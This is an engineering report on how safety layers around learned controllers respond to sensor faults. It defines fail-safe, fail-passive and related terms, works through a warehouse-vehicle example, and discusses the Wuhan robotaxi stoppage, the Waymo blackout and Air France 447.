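# Fail-safe and fail-passive responses to sensor failure in safety layers around learned controllers

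## Learned controllers, safety layers and the vocabulary of failure

A learned controller acquires its mapping from measurements to commands through training, whereas an ordinary controller follows a rule that an engineer wrote. Training can consist of imitating recordings of human operators, or of trial and error with a reward for good outcomes. Robot arms, drones and driverless cars use learned controllers, mostly for tasks that nobody has managed to capture in explicit rules. The learned rule is hard to read from the trained network, so when inputs are unlike the training data (out of distribution), engineers can rarely tell by inspection whether the controller will output a reasonable command or a dangerous one.

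Designers therefore seldom rely on the controller alone. They put a safety layer around it, which comprises:

- the sensors;
- the monitors, which raise an alarm when readings or behaviour look abnormal;
- a safety filter, which checks each command against the estimated state and changes it if it would lead to danger;
- a fallback, meaning the controller, procedure or person that takes over after an alarm.

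The safety layer is vulnerable to sensor failure because it also depends on measurements. A filter that keeps a vehicle from hitting a wall needs the distance to the wall, and if that distance is wrong, the filter can pass a command that causes a collision. Engineers have two broad remedies, both much older than current learned controllers. They can measure the same quantity with several sensors, so that losing one leaves the protection intact. Or they can detect that something is abnormal and have the system disengage without a dangerous movement. Much of the vocabulary for both remedies comes from aviation, nuclear power and computing, which use the terms differently.

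### One control cycle

An invented vehicle makes the arithmetic concrete. It carries goods through a warehouse under a learned controller and is driving at 2 m/s towards a wall. Its brakes slow it at 2 m/s², so from speed $v$ with deceleration $a$ it needs

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{2^2}{2 \cdot 2} = 1 \text{ m}$$

to stop, which takes one second. A range sensor reads the distance 50 times a second, or once every 20 milliseconds, and in that time the vehicle covers 4 cm. An independent reference, for instance a count of wheel turns since the last marker on the floor, gives an expected distance for each reading. The residual is the difference between the reading and that expectation. With everything in order it scatters around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 m.

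Within those 20 milliseconds, the sensor sends out a light pulse and times the echo. Processing turns the echo time into a distance and combines it with earlier readings to estimate the state, which here is just distance and speed. (A sensor together with the processing that turns its signal into a usable value is called a channel.) The learned controller takes the estimate, perhaps with a camera image, and outputs a command such as "hold 2 m/s". The safety filter checks whether the vehicle could still stop in time after obeying that command. It passes the command through unchanged if the vehicle could stop, and otherwise substitutes braking. The actuators, here the motor and the brakes, carry out the resulting command, and the cycle starts again.

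At 2 m/s, the filter must intervene when the estimated distance reaches 1 m. A real design would add a margin, but omitting it here keeps the effect of each fault easy to see. The controller and the filter use the same estimate, so one wrong distance can both cause a bad command and prevent the filter from correcting it.

Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, describe a design with the same structure. They train a controller to imitate recorded highway drivers. At each step, the network proposes an action, and the method computes a set of actions that each leave at least one safe continuation, even if the other drivers behave in the worst way the model allows. A final stage moves the proposal into that set. They call only this last stage the "safety layer", a much narrower meaning than the one above.

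In their analysis, adding the safety filter only after training can make the imitation error grow with the square of the length of the run, whereas the error grows linearly when the filter is present during training. Their intuition is that the filter's corrections carry the vehicle into states from which the controller never learned to recover. A filter can thus push a learned controller out of distribution even when every sensor is working correctly.

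The "fail-safe" in their title refers to handling a controller that fails to propose a safe action. The method takes the current state as an input, and its guarantee covers actions given that state. If a failed sensor makes that state wrong, the guarantee does not apply to the actual situation on the road.

### How measurements fail

Sensors can fail without going dead, and the type of fault matters because some faults show in the signal while others produce readings that look normal.

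| Fault | What arrives | Visible in the signal itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | No reading | Yes, if the receiver expects readings on a schedule |
| Frozen value | The same number again and again | Usually, while the vehicle moves |
| Bias | Readings off by a constant amount | No |
| Drift | Readings with a slowly growing error | No, as long as the growth is slow |
| Spike | One wild reading among good ones | Usually, if the jump exceeds what the vehicle's motion allows |
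| Delay | Correct readings, too late | Only with a trustworthy time stamp |
| Misreading | A correct signal that a trained network interprets wrongly | No |

Dropout is the easiest of these faults to handle because a missing reading is unmistakable. The only danger is software that silently reuses the last value, which turns the dropout into a frozen value. If the reading freezes at 3 m while the vehicle approaches a wall at 2 m/s, the last moment for braking comes one second later, and the vehicle hits the wall at full speed half a second after that. The frozen signal is evidence of a fault, since at that speed each reading should be about 4 cm lower than the one before. The evidence is weaker at a standstill. Many sensors jitter a little even when nothing moves, so an exact repetition is suspicious, but a coarse sensor may repeat the same reading when it is working properly.

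A bias leaves no such clue, because the readings still fall smoothly as the vehicle approaches the wall. If every reading is 0.3 m too long, the filter starts braking at an indicated distance of 1 m but a true distance of 0.7 m, and the vehicle reaches the wall at $\sqrt{4 - 4 \cdot 0.7} \approx 1.1$ m/s. Only a comparison with something outside the channel can reveal the error, and the residual provides that comparison. Drift can produce the same error gradually. If the error grows by 2 cm per second, it increases by only 0.4 mm between readings, far below the residual's 5 cm scatter, but reaches 0.3 m after fifteen seconds.

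Spikes do the most harm when they make the distance read too long. A false short reading causes a needless stop, but a false long one just as the filter should step in postpones braking by one cycle, during which the vehicle travels 4 cm. With no margin, the vehicle then reaches the wall at 0.4 m/s. Delay acts like a bias that depends on speed. A reading that is 0.1 s old is 0.2 m too long at 2 m/s but correct when the vehicle is parked, so a technician who checks the parked vehicle's sensor against a tape measure will not detect the delay.

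Misreading is a failure of learned perception that conventional sensor checks do not detect. Suppose the vehicle gets its distance from a camera and a trained network, and the wall is made of glass. The camera records the incoming light accurately, but the network outputs the distance to the shelves behind the glass. A test of the electronics finds no fault. A second camera with the same network will probably agree with the first, because both channels fail from one cause. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is the main threat to any scheme that relies on redundant sensors.

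### Words for what happens after a fault

Once a fault has occurred, the system will do something, and engineers have a family of compound words for the possibilities. In rough terms:

- a fail-operational system finishes its task;
- a fail-degraded system carries on with reduced performance;
- a fail-safe system ends in a condition of acceptable risk;
- a fail-silent system puts out nothing;
- a fail-passive system stops acting without a jolt.

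Most engineers would recognise these glosses, but the exact definitions conflict, and the conflicts change which designs qualify.

"Fail-passive" has an official meaning in automatic landing. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines a fail-passive system as one that, after a failure, "causes no significant deviation of aircraft flight path or attitude" in its advisory circular AC 20-191, *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* (2026). The FAA issued the circular on 20 May 2026 and lists it as active. Together with AC 120-118, a companion circular on operating approvals, it cancels *AC 120-28D* (1999), whose definition differs by one word but has the same meaning. AC 20-191 and AC 120-28D are both guidance, and the FAA describes conformity with AC 20-191 as voluntary.

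The European counterpart is Issue 2 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) specifications for all-weather operations, in *Easy Access Rules for All-Weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022). Its part on landing in very low visibility, *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022), makes the idea a requirement. The system must automatically detect and neutralise any failure condition that is not "extremely remote" before it significantly affects trim, flight path or attitude. (The FAA puts the upper end of "extremely remote" at one in ten million per flight hour or per event.) EASA allows the loss of the automatic landing itself far more often, up to once in a thousand approaches below the decision height, where the pilot must either have the required visual reference or abandon the approach.

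As those two figures show, a fail-passive system may stop working fairly often, provided it hardly ever does anything violent when it fails. This is acceptable only if someone can take over, so under EASA's guidance, a manual go-around should be safe from any point down to touchdown and need no exceptional skill.

The size of the deviation depends heavily on how soon recovery starts. The FAA circular's specimen flight manual for an aircraft with a fail-passive system gives the height lost after a simulated malfunction that drives the autopilot hard over. On approach, the loss is 23 feet if recovery starts one second after recognition, and negligible if it starts immediately. The figures are sample wording, but they show that a claim to be fail-passive depends on an assumed reaction time.

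Computer scientists use "fail-passive" differently. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, report that Avizienis and colleagues, writing on dependable and secure computing, call a system fail-passive when its output is stuck and fail-silent when it produces no output. For the warehouse vehicle, the two meanings of fail-passive can give opposite classifications. If the speed command sticks at "hold 2 m/s", the controller is fail-passive in the computing sense, even though the vehicle drives into the wall. Avizienis and colleagues classify a component's output regardless of its physical effects, whereas the FAA's definition concerns the motion of the aircraft.

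"Fail-safe" has even more meanings. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) attaches two conditions to it. First, the term has meaning only for a stated kind of failure and situation, since a system can be fail-safe against one failure and not another. Second, the failure must lead to safety directly, not by activating a redundant system. A spring-applied brake that an electric current holds open is fail-safe in this sense against loss of power, but it gives no protection against a distance reading that is 0.3 m too long.

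Other papers define these terms differently. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) reserves "fail-safe" for systems that suffer only benign failures, whose consequences are of the same order as the benefits of normal operation. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) defines the terms as successive levels. A fail-silent function shuts down so that its errors cannot spread, a fail-safe function must also switch to a safe state, and a fail-operational function keeps the same level of safety after a specific number of faults. The survey by Stolte and colleagues also found "fail-safe" used for a system "designed not to fail", which is close to the opposite of what most engineers mean.

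### The taxonomy of Stolte and colleagues

The recent versions of the automotive safety standards that Stolte and colleagues examined, ISO 26262 and the draft of ISO 21448, do not define these terms. Published definitions differ, for instance, on whether a fail-operational car carries on as before or keeps only a core function until it has reached a defined state. To distinguish the terms, Stolte and colleagues ask, in a fixed order, whether a fault is present, whether the system can maintain a safe state (one without unreasonable risk), whether it still provides its specified functionality, and whether its available performance reaches the nominal level expected of a fault-free system.

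Formally, let $f$ be a combination of faults. The operability $o(f)$ is 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its functionality, 0 if it is in a safe state without providing it, and −1 otherwise. With $p_a(f)$ for the available performance and $p_{nom}$ for the nominal one, the classes for a system with at least one fault are:

| Condition | Class |
|---|---|
| $o(f) = -1$ | fail-unsafe |
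| $o(f) = 0$ | fail-safe |
| $o(f) = 1$ and $p_a(f) < p_{nom}$ | fail-degraded |
| $o(f) = 1$ and $p_a(f) \geq p_{nom}$ | fail-operational |

The label applies to a system together with a combination of faults, which is the IAEA's point stated mathematically. According to the paper, a single combination that the design does not cover invalidates the label for the whole system. The claim "our vehicle is fail-operational" is therefore incomplete until it names the faults covered, as in "our vehicle is fail-operational for the loss of any one range sensor", which an assessor can check.

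The label also depends on where one draws the system boundary. Stolte and colleagues use the example of a steer-by-wire car with two electric motors on one steering rack. When motor A develops a fault, its protection forces it into a torque-free state. Considered alone, motor A is fail-safe for that fault. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B can deliver the full required range of torque, and fail-degraded if B delivers less but still enough to drive safely. Without an adequate motor B, the same torque-free state would leave a moving car without steering, so whether a component's state is safe depends on the other components.

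Stolte and colleagues cite Kopetz's work on real-time systems, which treats a safe state as a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer. If the computer shuts down cleanly while the vehicle is still rolling, the system is not in a safe state. Even a stationary vehicle may be unsafe, such as a warehouse vehicle that has stopped just behind a blind corner. Stolte and colleagues point out that, under one technical report's definition, the risk in a car's "minimal risk condition", which it reaches when it cannot finish a trip, can still exceed the accepted level.

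The taxonomy omits "fail-silent", partly because the literature does not clearly distinguish it from "fail-safe" and partly because true silence is hard to imagine. When a signal should be continuous, its sudden absence carries information. This is useful in a sensor, because a channel that goes quiet reveals a fault that would otherwise go unnoticed.

The scheme also has no separate class for "fail-passive", and this omission seems to matter. Its four criteria sort systems by the condition they can maintain after a fault. None measures how roughly a system behaves before it reaches that condition, which is all that the FAA's definition of fail-passive covers. A vehicle that swerves before it stops could fall into the same class as one that stops in a straight line. The vocabulary needs a term for how smoothly a controller hands over in mid-movement.

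### The usage adopted here, and the two designs

These terms have no generally agreed definitions, so the definitions below apply throughout this report. The last column applies them to the warehouse vehicle after a fault in its range sensor.

| Term | Meaning | The vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | After a stated failure, the system stays in or moves to a state of acceptable risk | It stands clear of the wall, where nothing will run into it |
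| Fail-passive | After a failure, the system stops acting without a significant disturbance and leaves control to someone or something else | The learned controller's commands cease without a lurch, and a simple braking routine takes over |
| Fail-operational | After a failure, the system completes its task with what remains | It makes its delivery on a second sensor |
| Fail-degraded | The system continues with reduced performance | It continues at 0.5 m/s, where it can stop in about 6 cm |
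| Fail-silent | A component stops giving output | The sensor sends nothing instead of a wrong number |

"Safe state" is used here in Kopetz's sense of a condition of the controlled object in which the risk is acceptable. "Fail-operational" is slightly broader here than in the taxonomy because it can include completing the task slowly with what remains. "Fail-degraded" is more exact where the loss of performance matters.

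The two remedies for an untrustworthy measurement are redundant measurement and fail-passive detection. Redundant measurement aims to keep a trustworthy value. Several channels measure the distance, and the controller and the filter receive a single value chosen by voting, a rule that forms one value or decision from several channels. If the rule takes the middle of three readings and one channel is 0.3 m too long, the result stays close to the truth and the vehicle keeps driving. Fail-passive detection removes the learned controller from control when the measurement can no longer be trusted. A monitor checks the residual, among other signs, and when it looks abnormal the fallback takes over. An error of 0.3 m is six standard deviations of the residual and is immediately obvious. An error of 0.1 m is only two standard deviations and is easily missed in the normal scatter, but the vehicle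 would still reach the wall at about 0.6 m/s.

Redundancy requires extra hardware, and a common cause can make all of it fail at once. Detection can work with a single main sensor and a rough reference, but each false alarm interrupts the work, and it requires a fallback that does not need the lost measurement.

Engineers often call the first design fail-safe. Strictly, redundancy that lets the work continue is fail-operational, and under the IAEA's criterion, safety that comes only through a redundant system is not fail-safe. The number of channels does not determine which term applies. A disagreement between two channels shows that something is wrong but not which channel is at fault, so two channels alone support withdrawal better than continuation. The specimen manual in the FAA circular, for example, has two autopilot channels for fail-passive operation.

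A system can also combine the two designs. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* gives the shorthand "fail-op, fail-op, fail-safe" for a system that withstands two failures and then behaves as a fail-safe one. EASA requires a fail-operational landing system to act as a fail-passive one after a first failure removes its fail-operational capability. A warehouse vehicle with three range sensors could likewise finish its delivery after the first sensor fails, then brake to a halt as soon as the remaining two disagree.

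## Deciding what happens when a measurement cannot be trusted

A designer should decide what the system will do without a measurement before choosing the sensors and monitors that will detect its loss. That decision depends largely on whether the controlled object has a safe state and whether the system can reach it without the missing measurement. The warehouse vehicle is an easy case because it is safe standing still almost anywhere in the building, and its brakes work without a distance reading.

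### Safe states in a plant, on a road and in the air

Process plants are often just as easy to shut down safely. If the thermometer of a heated chemical reactor fails, a trip system can cut the heating and close the feed valve. A spring usually shuts such a valve when it loses the compressed air or current that holds it open, so closing it needs no temperature reading. The reactor cools, and the company loses a batch. But a reaction that gives off heat still needs cooling after the feed has stopped, and nuclear fuel keeps producing heat long after the chain reaction has ended. These plants are safe only when they are both shut down and cooled, and the cooling has to run without the failed instrument.

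A stationary car is harmless at the kerb of a quiet street, but in the fast lane of an elevated road it is an obstacle. A driver who approaches at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 48 m to stop, and may not see a car stopped around a bend from that far away. A driverless car may therefore have to keep driving after a fault, perhaps for half a minute, and during that time it must still track its lane, its position and the traffic around it. It may well be able to do this after losing one of several cameras, but if it has lost its only means of locating itself, stopping in the lane may be the best option left.

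An aircraft in cruise cannot quickly reach a safe state, because it cannot stop in the air and the nearest runway may be hours away. An automated insulin pump has the same problem, though the danger develops more slowly. If its glucose sensor fails and the pump stops delivering insulin, a wearer with type 1 diabetes can be in danger within hours. If the pump keeps dosing on a falsely high reading, it can lower the wearer's blood sugar dangerously. A workable response is to switch to a preset background rate, which needs no glucose reading, and alert the wearer. In both examples, the learned controller may disengage only if something else takes over immediately.

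Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, review the planning literature and offer a notation that helps to separate the problems. They describe a vehicle by its state $x_k$ at step $k$, the command $u_k$, the sensor readings $y_k$ and a mode $\sigma_k$, such as "sensor working" or "sensor faulty":

$$x_{k+1} = f_{\sigma_k}(x_k, u_k), \qquad y_k = h_{\sigma_k}(x_k)$$

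A pure sensor fault changes only $h$, whereas a burst tyre changes $f$, the way the vehicle responds to commands. Safe operation requires a set of danger-free states in which some available command always keeps the vehicle inside the set. For the warehouse vehicle, this set contains every distance $d$ and speed $v$ with $d \geq v^2/2a$, because full braking from any of these states keeps the vehicle in the set. A failed range sensor does not change the set, but the vehicle can no longer determine whether it is inside.

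### The time available

A reachable safe state does not help if the system starts moving towards it too late. Two industries have their own terms for this time limit. In the process industry, whose functional safety standard is IEC 61511, the process safety time runs from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event, assuming the protective function does nothing. In ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, the fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Both times depend on the physical object and its situation, so a lower speed or a larger tank can lengthen them, but faster electronics cannot.

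The response has to fit within this limit. Detection, decision and actuation each take time, and their sum must be smaller than the time that remains before the response can no longer succeed:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{available}}$$

Take again the range sensor that freezes 3 m from the wall at 2 m/s. The fault-tolerant time interval is the 1.5 seconds until the unprotected collision, but the response has only the time until the vehicle reaches its braking distance of 1 m:

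$$t_{\text{available}} = \frac{d - v^2/2a}{v} = \frac{3 - 1}{2} = 1 \text{ s}$$

The vehicle does not have to reach standstill within the fault-tolerant time interval. If braking begins at the last moment, the vehicle stops two seconds after the fault, which is later than it would have collided without protection, but it hits nothing because braking makes the last metre take longer. ISO 26262 allows for this by letting the reaction to a fault end either in a safe state or in "emergency operation", a temporary mode that keeps the vehicle safe until it reaches a safe state. Controlled braking can count as emergency operation.

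The response times in this example are invented but plausible. The monitor raises an alarm after five identical readings (0.10 s), the switch to the fallback takes one cycle (0.02 s) and the brakes need 0.15 s to build up force. The total is 0.27 s, well under one second. If the sensor had frozen at 1.4 m, however, only 0.2 s would have been available. The vehicle would have begun to brake 0.86 m from the wall and hit it at about 0.75 m/s.

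The designer therefore has to budget for a fault at the worst moment, which is just before the filter would have stepped in. With a total response time $t$, the filter must intervene at

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\,t = 1 + 2 \cdot 0.27 = 1.54 \text{ m}$$

instead of 1 m. Driving at 1 m/s reduces this to 0.52 m. A person who needs ten seconds to understand the situation and press a button would require 21 m at the original speed, so a person can decide what the vehicle does after it has stopped, but usually cannot be the one who stops it.

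Slow faults fit this scheme badly because they have no definite onset. With the drift of 2 cm per second from the earlier example, a monitor that raises an alarm at an error of 0.2 m, four standard deviations of the residual, does so after about ten seconds. Until then, the filter works with a distance that is up to 0.2 m too long. For such a fault, the largest error that can go unnoticed matters more than the time to detect it. The extra 0.54 m is just enough here. The filter acts at a true distance of 1.34 m, switching and brake build-up use 0.34 m, and 1 m remains. The margin would not be enough if the drifting sensor then also froze.

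### Choosing a fallback

Six fallbacks recur in practice, and they differ mainly in what they need and in what they presuppose.

| Fallback | Sensors it needs | What it assumes about the receiver or the situation | How control returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | None, or a wheel count for extrapolation | Little changes during the gap | Automatically, when new readings match the extrapolation |
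| Stop at once | None for the distance, but working brakes | The spot is acceptable and traffic behind can react | After a check at standstill |
| Stop in a chosen place | Position and surroundings, from sensors that still work | A free place is within reach | After a check there |
| Simpler controller | A few measurements, none from the failed channel | The present state is one it can handle | After sustained agreement of the readings |
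| Human on board | Displays or a view that the fault has not affected | The person is alert, trained and has time to understand | The person switches the automation back on |
| Remote human | A working data link and usable pictures | Someone is free, and the delay does no harm | The person's answer releases the vehicle |

A fallback cannot be relied on if it depends on the failed sensor, and this dependence is often indirect. The warehouse vehicle's braking routine might never read the range sensor but still start from the shared state estimate, which already includes the bad readings. Two sensors may also share a power supply, a clock or a network cable. An assessor can find such links by listing every signal and supply that the fallback needs and crossing out everything the assumed fault could affect. If the fallback cannot carry out the manoeuvre with what remains, the design needs a different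 fallback for that fault.

Holding the last reading suits gaps of a few cycles. The warehouse vehicle travels 4 cm per lost reading, so a single dropout hardly matters. Extrapolation, which subtracts the distance the wheels have covered since the last good reading, is more accurate. With a wheel count accurate to 5%, its error grows by 0.1 m per second at full speed, compared with 2 m per second for a held reading. Holding the last *command* is more dangerous, since a command to hold 2 m/s may have been right only where the controller issued it.

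An immediate stop is appealing because it needs the least information, but it can hurt people. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* summarises TechCrunch's reporting on injuries to test drivers at two driverless-taxi companies, Waymo and Zoox. Sudden braking was the most common cause, often in response to debris that did not exist. Contractors at Zoox also told TechCrunch that the company's software sometimes shut down and caused an abrupt, dangerous stop. The evidence is anecdotal and the injury data incomplete, as TechCrunch acknowledged. Even so, stopping at full force on every doubtful reading would replace the risk of acting on a bad measurement with the risk of injury from braking.

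To stop in a chosen place, a vehicle needs working sensors and a place to go. Zheng and colleagues distinguish reactive methods, which switch to a fallback after the system has observed or reliably inferred a fault, from proactive methods, which keep several continuations open while the outcome is still uncertain. In the literature they reviewed, designers mostly handle internal faults reactively and use proactive planning more for the behaviour of other road users. For a car in a long tunnel, a purely reactive response to sensor faults seems too late, because there may be no bay within reach when the fault occurs. The car could instead always store a path to the next suitable bay that it can follow using only wheel counts and a gyroscope, and drive more slowly on stretches without a bay.

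A simpler backup controller keeps the object under control with fewer measurements, as the insulin pump does with its preset rate. But it has to start from whatever state the learned controller left the object in. A braking rule that works from 1 m/s may fail from 2 m/s, so the designer needs to prove that the backup can recover from every state in which the switch may happen.

A safety layer should return control more cautiously than it withdraws it. If it switches in both directions on the same threshold, an intermittent fault may make it alternate many times a minute, with a jolt each time. Engineers usually make the condition for return stricter. The warehouse vehicle, for example, might withdraw control after five bad readings but return it only after fifty good ones, which takes one second. Engineers also start the returning controller from the command currently in force, so that the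 motor command does not jump. A learned controller calls for further caution because the fallback may have brought the vehicle into a state that the training data did not contain. Geiger and Straehle suspected a similar problem with filters added after training. Returning control only at standstill, after a check, avoids most of these problems but interrupts the trip.

### Wuhan, March 2026: stopping at once, all together

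On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Police said the first stops occurred at 20:57 on major roads and elevated expressways, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). Witnesses described cars stuck in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, in a video cited in a Reuters report carried by Hong Kong's *The Standard*. The officer said that passengers could open the doors but that some hesitated to step into heavy traffic and called the police.

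The police account of the cause is short. It gives "system failure" as a preliminary finding, with no injuries and the investigation still open. The press supplied several more specific triggers, none of which the authorities have confirmed:

- The cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, and this set off a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. This version comes from 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, which gives no source for it.
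- Engineers at Baidu sent the cars a command to stop and collect data. Carscoops, a car news site, attributes this to one unnamed source and puts the number of cars at around 200.
- Something unexpected triggered a safety self-check. An industry insider offered this as a likely explanation to the Chinese outlet The Paper, as FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) relates.

The first and third could both be true. The second would mean that the cars were following a command rather than responding to a fault.

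An official finding could settle the matter, and on 2 April a transport official in Wuhan promised that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. 段 reported on 23 July, in *中國恢復核發無人計程車許可 百度、小馬智行股價齊走高*, that neither the Chinese government nor Baidu had publicly explained the cause, and FintecDaily wrote on 5 September that Apollo Go had still not disclosed it. Baidu did not immediately respond to Reuters after the incident, and Apollo Go had not answered written questions that another outlet sent on 26 August by the time that outlet's article appeared. The closest the operator has come to an explanation is a customer service agent telling a passenger on the night that there was a network fault. This is weak evidence, though it fits the first version better than the second.

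Stopping in the lane is open to criticism whichever trigger was the real one, because it leaves following drivers to deal with the hazard. Sources disagree on whether collisions resulted. 凤凰网 reported several rear-end collisions and Carscoops also mentioned collisions, but Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026), an agency report that draws on Bloomberg, reports no accidents.

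The simultaneous stops are a separate problem. 김 (2026), in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가*, reports an analysis by 36Kr and other Chinese media that a stop can be the right response for one car but endanger the city's traffic when dozens of cars stop together. An example with invented figures shows why assessing cars individually would miss this. If 500 cars each break down independently once in 1,000 hours of driving and block a lane for half an hour, an average of $500 \cdot 0.5 / 1000 = 0.25$ cars are blocking a lane at any moment. A hundred at once is practically impossible if breakdowns are independent, so a safety case that assumes independence would not include that scenario. A shared cloud service, a software update or a command to the whole fleet makes that assumption false.

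The help passengers received varied widely. One reached an agent about ten seconds after pressing the emergency button, but the car's screen had said staff would arrive within five minutes, and none had come after ten. Another told reporters that the system cut off repeated emergency calls and that getting through to the hotline took more than 20 attempts, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Local media reported passengers stuck for nearly two hours. Recovery crews are also part of the fallback, and here crews that can handle a few breakdowns a day had to reach a hundred cars in traffic jams those cars had caused.

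Officials responded more visibly than the company. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reported, citing unnamed sources, that China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles in April. China gradually resumed issuing them after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June. In August, Apollo Go was running again in three districts of Wuhan. A draft of China's new mandatory standard for automated driving would require a car to handle failures of communication or remote assistance on its own.

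### San Francisco, December 2025: waiting for a remote answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had prepared its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops. In some cases, though, a car sends a request to a human at a remote centre, who confirms its assessment before it proceeds but does not steer. On an ordinary day this check takes little effort. During the blackout, cars stood at intersections with their hazard lights on, and Waymo suspended the service until the next day.

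The cameras correctly registered that the lamps were off, so no sensor had failed, but the cars were missing an input they normally rely on, and their fallback was to ask a person for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that the outage produced a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. The resulting backlog delayed answers, which added to congestion on streets that were already overloaded.

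Waits in this kind of queue grow rapidly once requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten agents each need 30 seconds per request. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute, so at five a minute hardly any car waits. At 30 a minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one must wait 15 minutes for an answer. In reality, waiting cars send no new requests, which slows the growth, but they also block the cars behind them. The risk assessment for a single car might put the delay at a few seconds, which is normally correct but far too low when all the cars send requests at once.

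A request to a remote human should have a deadline and a default action for when it expires. If the default is to keep waiting, the designer has to judge whether it is acceptable for a car to do that in the middle of an intersection. A car that asks before entering the intersection has more options because it can still turn off or pull in.

Waymo's first reply, which Fortune (2025) printed, stressed the scale of the utility's failure, the company's contact with city officials and its commitment to adapting the technology. In a longer, more specific account a few days later, Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early deployment and was now refining them to suit a larger fleet. It was also giving the cars information about regional power outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively, and it promised better emergency plans and more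 training for first responders. The figure of 7,000 crossings is hard to interpret because Waymo published neither the number of requests nor the length of the delays. A commentary published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, called for the company to be much more forthcoming in general.

Specialists doubted that Waymo's remedy goes far enough. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and once advised the US road safety regulator, told Reuters in a report carried by the Cyprus Mail that remote operators exist for when the automation does not respond as it should. She called for federal rules and for backup remote operations in case of catastrophic failure. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University wanted regulators to demand proof that operators could handle an earthquake. Waymo's change gives cars information about power cuts, which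 reduces the number of requests they send to remote operators during one, but an earthquake could damage roads and mobile networks together, so cars would need help more often and have fewer ways to request it.

### Air France 447: handing over to the pilots

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft had no learned controller, but its automation did what a fail-passive system is meant to do when it detected that its airspeed readings were unreliable and left control to the pilots. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French investigation authority BEA, reconstructs the flight from its recorders.

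The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that use air pressure to measure airspeed. The speed on the left display dropped from about 275 to 60 knots, and the speed on the standby instrument dropped moments later. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls.

| Time after autopilot disconnection | What happened |
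|---|---|
| 0 s | The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnect; the copilot in the right seat takes control and pulls the nose up |
| 11 s | The other copilot remarks that they have lost the speeds |
| About 31 s | The speed on the left display is valid again |
| 46 s | The stall warning begins to sound continuously; the flying copilot applies full thrust and continues to pull up |
| About 61 s | All three displayed speeds agree |
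| About 97 s | The captain returns; soon afterwards the stall warning stops |
| 263 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the usual recovery begins with lowering the nose. The copilot mostly raised it instead. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, by which time the original sensor fault was nearly over. It then fell at around 10,000 feet per minute.

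The crew had a fallback that did not need airspeed, which was to set a known pitch angle and thrust that together give a predictable speed. Shortly before the fault, the aircraft had been flying steadily with its nose about 2.5 degrees up. By keeping that attitude and thrust, the crew could probably have bridged the half minute until the first display recovered. BEA found that they never connected the loss of the airspeed readings with the appropriate procedure. The crew's own inputs greatly shortened the time before the continuous stall warning, which came after 46 seconds. A time budget that treats the human as a component with a fixed delay cannot account for this effect.

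The pilots were experienced, with between 2,900 and 11,000 flying hours. All three had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, but BEA found that the copilots had not practised it at high altitude, where the margin between normal flight and a stall is narrower. The flight control system's response also made the aircraft harder to fly. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the system reacted as designed by rejecting the air data, disengaging the autopilot and reverting to a control law with fewer protections. The pilots lost the automation and part of their stall protection at the same moment, at night and in turbulence.

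It is debatable how much the handover was to blame. BEA's director at the time, Jean-Paul Troadec, traced the origin of the accident to the blocked probes but said that it resulted above all from the crew losing situation awareness, according to a Flight Safety Foundation report on the investigators' presentations. Even so, if a withdrawal is safe only when the receiver understands the situation within seconds, that understanding is a design assumption that someone has to test. BEA's 41 recommendations covered training, cockpit ergonomics, certification and flight recorders. Air France changed its aircraft maintenance and equipment, reference documents and crew training, and Airbus and the European regulator also took measures.

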